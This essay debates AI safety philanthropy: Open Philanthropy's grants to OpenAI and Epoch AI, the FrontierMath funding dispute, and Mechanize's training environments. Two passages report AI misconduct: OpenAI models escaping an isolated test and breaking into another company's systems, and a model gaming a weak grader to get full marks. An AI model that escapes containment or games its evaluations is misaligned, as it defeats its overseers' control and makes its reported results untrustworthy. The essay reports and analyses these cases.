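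Coefficient Giving is likely to handle much of the new money. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, along with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main channels expected for the money. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to The Next Web. Berger is more cautious about his organisation's share. He expects it may grow a lot, but he told a public discussion in July that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

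An investment that critics count as acceleration may end up paying for a great deal of safety work. The timing weakens this defence, because the money becomes available only after the company has built its models and other companies have responded. Safety groups that depend on Anthropic shares would also lose income if a law they supported made Anthropic less valuable. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warned in The New Indian Express that they tend to redirect their programmes "toward where the money is". She also pointed out that Anthropic is setting up its fund as a wholly owned company, so Anthropic controls the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. A foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns.

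## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the view that faster AI is good

The founders of Mechanize came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had paid to study the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 they announced a company that would speed up that progress. Supporters of Anthropic's founders can argue that Anthropic makes AI less dangerous, but Mechanize's founders don't offer that defence for their company. They think faster progress is good, so their critics have had to argue about whether acceleration does any harm as well as about who caused it.

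### What Epoch promised and who paid for it

Epoch gathers data on AI models, such as the computing power used to train them, and forecasts what later models will be able to do. Seven people founded it in April 2022, including Jaime Sevilla, who became its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. In *Announcing Epoch* (2022), they promised to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, so that grantmakers, policymakers and researchers could plan for it. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised them.

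One reader of the announcement worried that such work might get more people excited about building bigger models. Someone from Epoch replied that the group had dropped projects, or cut information from an article, at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The same person also argued that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such topics openly, and that talk about scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more because they already had huge incentives to do so.

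In early 2023 Epoch posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum for $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023. It said it aimed to "enable better governance during this economic transition" by studying when new developments might come and what could influence AI progress. The appeal included no promise to slow AI down and no claim that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

That April, Open Philanthropy granted Epoch $6.9 million, more than the whole target. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for understanding the pace of AI progress and forecasting its economic effects, but filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The funder presumably hoped that better forecasts would reduce those risks, but Epoch had promised only the forecasts.

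According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, Open Philanthropy made four grants to Epoch from June 2022 to April 2024, worth $13.2 million in total. That was about nine-tenths of the donations Epoch lists for the period before Mechanize. Most of the rest came in January 2025, including $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round. (Epoch dates the last of the four grants, $4.1 million over two years, to April 2024, whereas Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives February 2025.)

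Open Philanthropy gave Epoch another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month of the Mechanize announcement. Under its new name, it has given $26.1 million in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. Epoch has received about $47.8 million from this funder in total.

Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, government agencies and investment firms. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects them to gain most when its work matters most. Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, covering gifts up to January 2025, disclosed the stocks and the contracts with AI companies and promised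 impartial research, but did not mention neutrality about AI progress.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's donors and collaborators had a reason to question its openness three months before Mechanize. In November 2024 Epoch launched FrontierMath, a mathematics test. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, which they were told to keep secret, and many people assumed that no AI company would see the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch released a new version of its paper the same day, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

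In January, Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a reserve set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else.

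Epoch had also agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without permission. It asked for permission before the November launch and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. That explains why Epoch didn't tell the public. But the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it told only some of them. Besiroglu apologised, and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

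The press covered the story, and Meyer (2025) called it a "benchmarking scandal" in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. Some critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on unseen problems.

Whether OpenAI trained on the answers matters less to the charge of acceleration, since having the test would help its developers either way. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system, and would have refused to help a developer. They had a fair complaint even if the benchmark didn't speed up AI development, because Epoch withheld a fact they needed to decide whether to contribute.

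OpenAI paid for most of this work, although Open Philanthropy's general support helped keep Epoch running at the time. Open Philanthropy gave the $70,000 to improve FrontierMath two months after the dispute.

### What Mechanize sells

Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize in mid-April 2025. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Sevilla stayed at Epoch. Epoch's X account shared the announcement and wished the founders luck.

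In its launch statement, Mechanize promised "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" for automating the whole economy. Its main product is the environments, which AI companies use for reinforcement learning, or training a model by rewarding it for good results.

Suppose an environment contains the software of an online shop that charges some customers twice. To fix the fault, the model reads the code, changes it and runs it. A grading program then puts a few hundred orders through the shop and counts how many come out right, and this score is the reward. The AI company has the model attempt the task many times and adjusts it to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. After thousands of different tasks, the model should also get better at repairing software it has never seen. The company can check this by giving it new tasks with the training switched off,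 which makes the environment an exam.

Good graders are hard to write. If none of the test orders involves a refund, a model that breaks refunds while fixing the double charge will get full marks, and training will reinforce the mistake.

Mechanize sells environments to the leading AI companies and doesn't train models itself. It is focusing on software engineering first. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*, its founders consider today's environments too simple because they lack internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with. The founders want to combine richer simulated offices with recordings of people at work to produce a "drop-in remote worker" that can plan, delegate and correct its own mistakes.

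In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which puts its staff at 30 to 50. One of the three investors was Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman from OpenAI in 2023. The valuation reflects what investors expect AI companies to pay for environments, but it is weak evidence of how much Mechanize has improved any model. The Information reported that Fleet, a major competitor in selling environments, had gone from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualized revenue within about a year.

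### The case for going faster

The founders' argument starts from how much people could gain. Mechanize estimates that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If machines could do the same work cheaply, and people could add more of them as needed, output would no longer depend on the number of workers. Mechanize expects "explosive economic growth", much higher living standards, and goods that nobody can imagine yet. Besiroglu wants this to happen "as fast as possible", according to a *New York Times* quotation in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

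It is less clear whether most people would share in the abundance. Dyos reported that Besiroglu told TechCrunch wages would rise, because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. But if a company succeeds in automating all work, there will be no such roles. Besiroglu also said that people have income from rents, dividends and welfare. That's true, but someone who owns nothing would then depend entirely on welfare, and therefore on governments choosing to pay it.

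The founders also think the arguments about AI risk are weak. They had debated these arguments in public for years, Barnett especially. They expect the value of AI to come mainly from ordinary work, not from what Mechanize calls "geniuses in a data center". In their view, AI will take over one kind of task after another, faults will show up while they are still small, and companies will fix them because customers won't pay for a worker that disobeys. In 2025 one founder thought that AI able to do everything people can was 30 to 40 years away, which would leave a lot of time for these fixes.

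This optimism is harder to hold now than it was in April 2025, because OpenAI's models have since escaped from an isolated test and broken into another company's systems. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to control its models even when it has strong commercial reasons to do so, though it doesn't show that AI will take over the world.

The cost of delay is, to my mind, the hardest part of their case for critics to dismiss.

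Roughly 60 million of the world's about 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, 0.75% of everyone alive would die for each year it was delayed. Counting only people now living, a year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent just one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

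This arithmetic is crude and leaves out poverty and illness, which also count against delay. But it shows that the case for delay depends heavily on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 15% would favour waiting a year if that removed a twentieth of it, while someone who puts it at 1% would want the year to remove three-quarters. People who give weight to future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction, since extinction would prevent those generations from living.

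Sevilla has made a personal version of this argument. He wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI", so that people could benefit earlier, and that whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20 might make a big difference to his older relatives. He would refuse to wait 100 years even if that cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting that long if the risk fell by a factor of 100. He isn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he does worry about concentration of power and people gradually losing their influence.

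Some effective altruists were disappointed that he put his family first, because they try to give everyone's interests equal weight. But earlier medical advances would help other people's parents as much as his. He actually disagrees with them about how to weigh people alive now against future generations, and about how dangerous AI is.

Sevilla also said that his views were not Epoch's. He had co-founded it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and thought a range of opinions among the staff helped Epoch forecast well. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read warnings about rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagreed with both. This is a good reason not to treat Epoch as a campaign for faster AI, but its work may still affect the pace of AI.

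A last argument for going faster is that the technology will come anyway. With $60 trillion in wages at stake, somebody will try to automate the work, and Fleet's growth suggests that AI companies can buy environments elsewhere. This helps defend the founders against the charge of causing harm, but it equally weakens their claim to be doing good, because both depend on Mechanize changing the date of automation. If Mechanize brings automation forward by a month, abundance comes a month sooner and there is a month less to prepare.

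### Two complaints against the founders

Critics of Mechanize often conflated two complaints. The first is that the company does harm, and whether it does is independent of where its founders worked before. The second is that the founders used money meant for AI safety to work against that purpose, which could be true even if faster AI is good.

The case for harm rests partly on the choice to automate software engineering first. AI companies employ many software engineers to build their models, so a model that does this work well can help build its successor. That makes it hard to separate automating ordinary jobs from speeding up the "geniuses in a data center". Critics who fear misaligned AI would rather see people automate safety research. Others found the alarm excessive, because start-ups with enormous ambitions are common and most fail.

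The complaint about money drew the angriest language. Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor". Testing the complaint requires knowing what Mechanize is accused of taking.

Mechanize doesn't seem to have taken a grant. No critic has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy funded it, and one critic who had implied this withdrew the claim. Barnett said that Mechanize was a new, separate entity and that none of the philanthropic donations he had received in the past funded it.

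Some critics suspected that Mechanize would use Epoch's results. Barnett replied that the founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from their earlier jobs. One critic objected that the word "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. It could, but an imprecise denial isn't evidence of misuse. Mechanize couldn't lawfully have sold FrontierMath's core problems, which belonged to OpenAI, and anyone can read Epoch's published research. Epoch's work did overlap somewhat in subject with Mechanize's. In January 2025 Epoch was working on a test of how well models use computers, and it lists a software engineering benchmark that it built that year with METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. The overlap makes the question reasonable, but the claim remains unproven.

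Safety grants more plausibly helped Mechanize through salaries. Besiroglu and Erdil were still at Epoch when they announced the company, and Epoch got most of its donations from Open Philanthropy, so safety money probably paid part of their wages while they were preparing to leave. It isn't publicly known how much of that preparation they did during working hours. An essay from the founders' time at Epoch argued that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, which is the idea behind Mechanize, but publishing that kind of argument was part of Epoch's job.

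They took knowledge and reputation with them, as anyone leaving a job does. Suppose a charity for gambling addicts paid an institute to count problem gamblers, and the institute's best statistician then left to design slot machines. The charity would have the counts it paid for, and the statistician may never have promised to oppose gambling. The charity would still feel wronged, and would hesitate to share its data with the institute again.

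Barnett argued that no ordinary social or legal norm obliges someone to follow a former funder's preferences forever, and that, as far as he knew, the grant that supported him had never mentioned slowing AI down. He is right that there is no permanent duty, but a critic can ask for less, such as a waiting period like the ones many governments impose before former officials may take certain jobs in industry. The critic can also point to the effect on forecasting groups, which need people who doubt the risks. Safety-minded colleagues will be less open with these sceptics if they expect them to found AI companies. A funder may then prefer to hire only people who agree with it, which would make the forecasts worse.

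The founders' positions also differ. Barnett was an employee who had been open about his views, and it was up to Epoch and its funders to decide whether those views mattered. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and helped present it to donors as a way to improve governance, so he owed them more of an explanation. But neither man is known to have broken a promise. On the public evidence, the founders disappointed the people who paid for their work, but the charge that they misused the money is unproven.

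### Should Epoch have returned what it hadn't spent?

In 2023 Epoch asked for enough money to last until September 2025. Over that time its director, Sevilla, became more sceptical about the risks of AI. One participant in the dispute therefore asked whether a group whose views change should offer to return its unspent grants. The donors might not have funded two years in advance if they had known how his views would change.

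The argument is strongest when an organisation's work changes. If a left-wing campaign group moves to the centre, it shouldn't spend the left's donations on its new programme. Epoch kept producing the data and forecasts it had described in 2023, so donors still got what they had paid for. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours should also repay its donors, since it had shifted its focus to AI. That shift was larger than any publicly known change in Epoch's work.

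If a research group had to repay its donors whenever opinions changed, its director would have a financial reason to hide any change of mind, and its staff would have a reason not to follow the evidence. A narrower rule seems fairer. A group should tell its donors promptly when its leaders' views have changed in a way that might matter to the donors, and it should offer to return unspent money if it stops doing the work it described or can no longer keep a promise. A funder that wants more can put it in the grant agreement.

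Epoch's largest donor doesn't appear to have wanted its money back. The $8.5 million grant of April 2025 is weak evidence of this, because Open Philanthropy may have decided on it before the founders announced Mechanize. The $22.7 million grant of October 2026 is much better evidence, because Coefficient Giving made it, its largest to Epoch, after Sevilla had been on record for a year and a half as favouring faster AI. This doesn't show that smaller donors approve, such as Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000 in March 2023, but they too can decide whether to give again.

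## The case that the grants were a mistake

In 2024 Stephen Fowler argued that nobody involved in recommending the $30 million for OpenAI should have any further say in decisions about AI safety. He named Karnofsky and Christiano in particular. The argument appeared in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* on LessWrong, an internet forum that many AI safety researchers read. He reasoned that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, that this was the default outcome, and that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game". He added that he knew nothing about how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

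Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, took Fowler to mean that the grant was so obviously bad, given what was known at the time, that people should think much less of everyone who made it. Fowler confirmed this. A weaker claim, that the grant was simply a bad decision, could be true even if Fowler's is false. Most of the arguments in the thread are relevant only to the weaker claim.

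### Did OpenAI put capabilities first?

Few readers disputed the first premise, and later events have mostly supported it. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. But his doubts about safety apply to the whole industry, so they don't show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals.

The OpenAI nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The 2019 figure is a third of one year's instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant, so most of the money due that year presumably stayed in the bank or went into the new company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the nonprofit gave away $7.6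 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley.

But the nonprofit's expenses probably fell more because staff and research moved into the company than because its aims changed. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI pursued its charitable purpose. The nonprofit also came out of the 2025 conversion with 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it has pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. The stake and the pledge count in OpenAI's favour and should be weighed against its years of low spending.

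Shlegeris replied to the first premise that "OAI is bad" doesn't show that the grant was bad. Open Philanthropy had paid mainly for a partnership that might make OpenAI more careful, so the grant should be judged against what OpenAI would have been like without the money and without Karnofsky on its board. Fowler accepted that the grant wasn't meant to speed OpenAI up. Another reader was less sure, because Open Philanthropy had also expected some benefit from the money itself.

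Fowler then argued that the partnership had achieved little, because the board could not remove Altman. Shlegeris replied that prediction markets had for a while thought Altman might well stay out, and that if he had, Fowler would have judged the partnership differently. Fowler said this moved him slightly, though he thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the average bettor. Shlegeris is right that the outcome was in doubt, but a vote that nearly succeeded in 2023 is little evidence of what the seat accomplished in the years before. The meetings were private, so Karnofsky may have prevented things that outsiders never heard of, or he may have had little effect.

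Some critics thought the mistake came after the grant. One reader still thought $30 million for a seat on that board might have been reasonable, but was surprised that safety advocates hadn't fought harder to keep their seats.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected to Karnofsky's answer when someone asked him in 2022 whether OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it. Karnofsky replied that he didn't know and hadn't signed such an agreement himself. Dai thought he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI or asked a sympathetic director to investigate. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but Toner was on it. If the point of the grant was influence from inside, Dai wrote, "it was played terribly". That criticism could be fair even if the decision to make the grant in 2017 was sound.

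### Was this the default outcome?

Fowler's second premise was that people and companies seldom turn down huge profits or power. Donors should therefore distrust altruistic promises that will require giving up a great deal and that nobody can easily enforce. This argument fits the OpenAI grant fairly well, since Open Philanthropy gave general support and got one of six board seats.

Several readers objected that OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017. Fowler answered that power was an attraction anyway, and another reader pointed out that a nonprofit can become very rich as long as it doesn't pay its profits to owners. Someone else thought the premise would rule out large gifts to any group. Fowler said he meant only groups whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence, where the rewards for breaking a promise might be exceptional.

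A harder objection for Fowler is that a bad default is a reason to intervene. One reader mostly agreed with all three premises but rejected his conclusion, because something hard to influence can still be worth trying to influence. This reader thought the grant had looked great when it was made but in hindsight had probably done more harm than good.

Suppose Open Philanthropy had estimated an 80% chance that OpenAI would neglect safety without the grant and a 70% chance with it. Neglect would still have been the most likely outcome, but a ten-point reduction could easily have been worth $30 million. Critics who call the grant a bad bet need to show that the likely reduction was much smaller, or that the grant did enough harm to outweigh it.

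### Approval, recruits and silence

A grant could do harm through its endorsement effect, by signalling that the recipient is trustworthy. Fowler argued that Open Philanthropy's support had helped OpenAI make its product look safer than it was. From what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, he also thought the support had led people to work there. Another commenter asked why critics focused on the money, when years of capabilities work by people from the AI safety community were surely worth far more than $30 million.

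One critic described the grant as a trade in which OpenAI gave up a board seat in return for money, recruits and the goodwill of people who might otherwise have denounced it. The critic said many effective altruists privately thought OpenAI was harmful but kept quiet or went to work there. In the critic's view, OpenAI no longer needed their approval after ChatGPT made it famous, and Altman could do without the directors they trusted.

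The critic admitted to being far from the events and not very confident in the argument. One reader objected that it made Altman out to be uniquely cunning. Another noted that he was only co-chair of the board at the time of the grant and didn't become chief executive until two years later. Still, the argument doesn't depend on anyone having a plan, because a respected funder's approval can attract recruits and soften critics even if nobody intends it to.

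Defenders of the grant reply that Open Philanthropy was buying influence and had not certified that OpenAI was safe. That fairly describes its intentions, but a young researcher choosing an employer may have noticed only that the main AI safety funder had given OpenAI $30 million and sent its own director to help run it. Defenders also say that most of these recruits would have joined OpenAI without the grant, and that some of them did useful safety work there.

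Nobody seems to have good data on whether Open Philanthropy's approval drew safety-minded recruits to OpenAI. It would help to ask people who joined between 2017 and 2020 what persuaded them. DeepMind would be a useful comparison. If it attracted as many safety-minded recruits without a similar grant, Open Philanthropy's approval probably mattered little.

It is even harder to establish whether funding kept people quiet, because criticism that someone decides not to publish leaves no trace. Some people in AI safety have complained that Open Philanthropy's grantees avoid advocating policies that might hurt Anthropic. In reply to such doubts, one person posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies, including several grantees who had graded the companies for a safety index. The list was a convenience sample, so it shows that grantees could speak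 out but not how many held back.

Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Shlegeris's arguments should be judged on their merits, but his organisation depends on the funder he was defending. On the other hand, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and the resulting report described one of the worst incidents in OpenAI's history.

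By 2025 some critics had extended the argument to Anthropic, saying that safety-minded investors and career advisers had lent credibility to a company whose founders had led the effort to scale up OpenAI's models and then competed to build better ones. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans, but also to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

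Tallinn said the signal had made him hesitate too, before he led the first funding round. He wasn't sure, but he thought it plausible that investors like him had helped Anthropic recruit at the start. He didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, since he believed venture capitalists would have supplied the money. But with this he addressed only the complaint about money, because a venture capitalist couldn't have vouched for Anthropic to people worried about AI as Tallinn could.

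### What else the money could have bought

Fowler gave rough estimates of what else $30 million could have done. It could have run an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 one. It could also have bought a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety every year for three to five years, or saved the lives of about 1,300 children. He argued that the grant therefore had to do $30 million worth of good to break even, before counting the harm.

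He is right that a grant shouldn't count as a success merely because it did some good. But the comparison with MIRI is misleading, because Good Ventures could afford to fund both OpenAI and MIRI, and Open Philanthropy did recommend money for MIRI later that year. Moskovitz and Tuna still have so much left to give that the $30 million probably displaced a much less promising grant far in the future. Karnofsky's time may have been scarcer than the money, since he planned to visit OpenAI weekly while running Open Philanthropy.

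Funding MIRI for another ten years instead might have carried some of the same risk of speeding up AI development as funding OpenAI. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, pointed out that MIRI had done a lot to create interest in artificial general intelligence, and that by its own standards it had failed to produce good alignment researchers.

### Could friends of OpenAI judge it?

Fowler quoted Open Philanthropy's disclosure of Karnofsky's ties to Dario Amodei and Christiano. The worry is that Karnofsky would have found it awkward to tell two people he lived with that their laboratory didn't deserve the money, and even more awkward to tell them it was dangerous.

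Dai thought the episode reflected badly on those involved, but less on Christiano, who was only a technical adviser and was less responsible for predicting how OpenAI's leaders would behave. Fowler wanted "objective third parties" to re-examine every major decision these people had a part in. A reader asked who would count as objective, and suggested looking instead for people with good judgement or people who had predicted the problem. Fowler agreed that the second was a better standard.

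In a field this small, nearly everyone who understood OpenAI well in 2017 would have known someone who worked there. Such ties were hard to avoid but could still be harmful, so they are a good reason for an outside review. To show that they changed the decision, though, a critic would need to know who advised on the grant and whether anyone without a tie objected.

Staff continue to move from the funder to the organisations around AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. Observer reported that Jacob Trefethen, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, left to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases. Berger still found it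 necessary to tell an interviewer, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Jobs that people took years later can't have biased the 2017 grant, but they do give today's grantmakers a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

### Blame and consequences

Fowler's third premise was that decision makers need to face repercussions. One reader doubted this, arguing that these people already believe AI could kill them and everyone they know, and that losing standing seven years later is a small penalty by comparison. Ben Pace, another participant, replied that people worry about their long-term reputations all the time.

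Joe Collman warned that punishing bad outcomes would discourage good bets. A funder whose grant goes wrong gets the blame, while hardly anyone notices a funder who turned down a project that would have done enormous good. The safest way to look like a good grantmaker would then be to make dull grants. Collman thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious and missed most of the possible value by avoiding unclear bets. But he distinguished wasting a lot of money for reasons that are hard to explain from funding something that was clearly likely to do great harm, and he wanted any punishment to be only for the latter. That would leave hits-based giving intact.

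Dukakis objected to Fowler's demand because it called for repercussions before anyone had investigated. He wanted something like the blameless reviews that Google's engineers conduct after a failure, in which they assume everyone meant well and look for the causes. Staff who expect punishment hide what they know, and an inquiry into the OpenAI grant would need Karnofsky and Christiano to cooperate.

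Another commenter replied that such reviews work inside a company, where a manager can order one and act on the results. It was unclear who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. This is a good point, and Dukakis accepted that it changed things. He said he would have been much more sympathetic if Fowler had asked for an investigation or an apology.

Fowler wanted to exclude Karnofsky and Christiano, but both have kept their influence, Karnofsky at Anthropic and Christiano on OpenAI's safety committee. This could mean that people in AI safety face no consequences for their mistakes, as Fowler feared, or that those who know the two best still trust their judgement. Dai, who criticised both of them, thought Fowler's ban might go too far.

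To establish the weaker claim, critics would have to show that the expected harm outweighed the expected benefit given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, including the likely effects on recruitment. They wouldn't have to show that anyone had acted badly. Justifying the ban would require much more. One commenter proposed asking how leaders had treated people who disagreed with them. By that test, a leader who says "this is a tough call" and is wrong may deserve to stay, but one who used their influence to drown out objections doesn't. Evidence that well-informed people had warned Karnofsky and that he had dismissed them would support Fowler's conclusion, but nobody in the thread produced any.

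## The case that the grants were reasonable

The $30 million grant came with one of six seats on OpenAI's board. At OpenAI's valuation in November 2026, the same sum would buy about one forty-thousandth of the company and no say in its decisions. Defenders of the grant see it as a bargain. They argue that if a few companies will determine how safely powerful AI is developed, a funder worried about the worst outcomes should want a vote at one of them early, while a philanthropist's money still matters to the company. The funder needn't agree with the company about everything. Open Philanthropy expected productive discussions with OpenAI about reducing the risks partly because the two started from different assumptions.

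### A slightly faster race for a more careful OpenAI

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what would have happened if safety donors had not supported AI companies early on. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant that OpenPhil has made" in terms of counterfactual benefit. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence, that this had led to more emphasis on alignment, and that the price was low. Like Shlegeris, he was defending a funder of his own organisation.

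Another member, Nick Laing, objected that neither Greenblatt nor Open Philanthropy had mentioned acceleration. He thought the grant could be strongly net negative if it had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race between AI companies. Greenblatt replied that making the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be "an amazingly good trade". But he added that the answer depended heavily on the numbers, and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. Laing liked the argument but still felt that a race 0.1% faster would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, though he was so unsure that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

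To illustrate what the trade depends on, assume some made-up numbers: powerful AI is ten years away, 1,000 people outside OpenAI work on safety, and OpenAI has 200 researchers. If "5% more focused" means ten more of the 200 work on alignment, OpenAI does an extra 100 person-years of alignment work over the decade. A faster race would leave the 1,000 people outside less time for their work.

| Race faster by | Time lost | Safety work lost outside OpenAI |
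| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 53 minutes | 0.1 person-years |
| 0.1% | under 4 days | 10 person-years |
| 1% | 5 weeks | 100 person-years |
| 5% | 6 months | 500 person-years |

On these numbers, Greenblatt's trade is excellent, and the grant breaks even at a speed-up of 1%. Laing's instinct about 0.1% would be right only if a year of alignment work inside OpenAI achieved less than a tenth of what a year of safety work achieves elsewhere. Laing did say his answer depended on how much alignment work can achieve inside a company focused on capabilities.

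Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method helped make ChatGPT a success, so some of the extra focus on alignment may also have sped up the AI race. But researchers inside a leading company can study models that nobody else has and can change how the company trains them.

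Greenblatt thought staff mattered much more than money. He guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and said most people he talked to would give a lower figure. The main harm he could imagine from the grant was that it had seemed to endorse OpenAI and so drew some of these people there. He thought their presence was probably good on balance, because they gained influence and did safety work, and he said the grant wasn't the reason most of them were there.

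But the grant could do a lot of harm without causing most of the speed-up. Five weeks, the break-even point in the table, is only a fifth of six months and a thirtieth of three years. Greenblatt's defence therefore works only if the grant caused a very small part of the speed-up he describes, or if the recruits did a great deal of good at OpenAI.

### Did the seat change anything?

The 5% was hypothetical. Moskovitz has said that, in practice, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He also said that it is hard to tell how much difference any one director makes. Someone on the forum recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the grant had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept secret. That may be true, but it is secondhand and nobody outside can check it.

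On the day Remmelt posted his question, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one participant thought this suggested that the grant had been worthwhile. Will Aldred replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The amount used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year, or roughly 300-fold over four years, so the promised amount would soon be tiny by comparison. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of this work. Karnofsky had left the board almost two years before the promise, and no public evidence connects the promise to him or to Toner.

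The main objection to the influence argument is that the influence didn't last beyond 2023. On 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Altman, one forum member still thought it good that safety-minded people had some influence over OpenAI, but worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less careful laboratory or come back and remove those people from the board. Within days Altman had returned and Toner and McCauley were off the board, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts.

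A defender can reply that early influence may matter long after it ends. The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI's new for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, and without that control the board could not have dismissed Altman. But Open Philanthropy had justified the size of the grant partly by how important OpenAI would be if transformative AI came early. A board vote would have been most valuable in the years just before transformative AI arrived, when Open Philanthropy no longer had the seat.

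Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board in 2026 shows that safety-minded people can regain some influence at OpenAI. But it's hard to credit this to the grant, since he already worked there when Open Philanthropy made it. His position is also limited, because he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would be the best evidence of whether Karnofsky had real influence. They might show that OpenAI delayed a release, enlarged its alignment team or kept the nonprofit in charge because he pressed for it, or that he raised concerns and the other directors ignored him. Testimony from directors who disagreed with him would also be valuable. Failing that, someone could compare how the share of researchers working on alignment changed at OpenAI and at DeepMind after he joined OpenAI's board. A rise at OpenAI alone would suggest that his seat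 mattered, although Christiano and Dario Amodei might have caused it without him.

### Karnofsky's verdict in 2023

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (January 2023), Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that some of his grants did harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable". He said it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would otherwise have been doing similar things.

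He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said the board seat was "for a few years", which supports the reader's claim to Loeber that it wasn't permanent.

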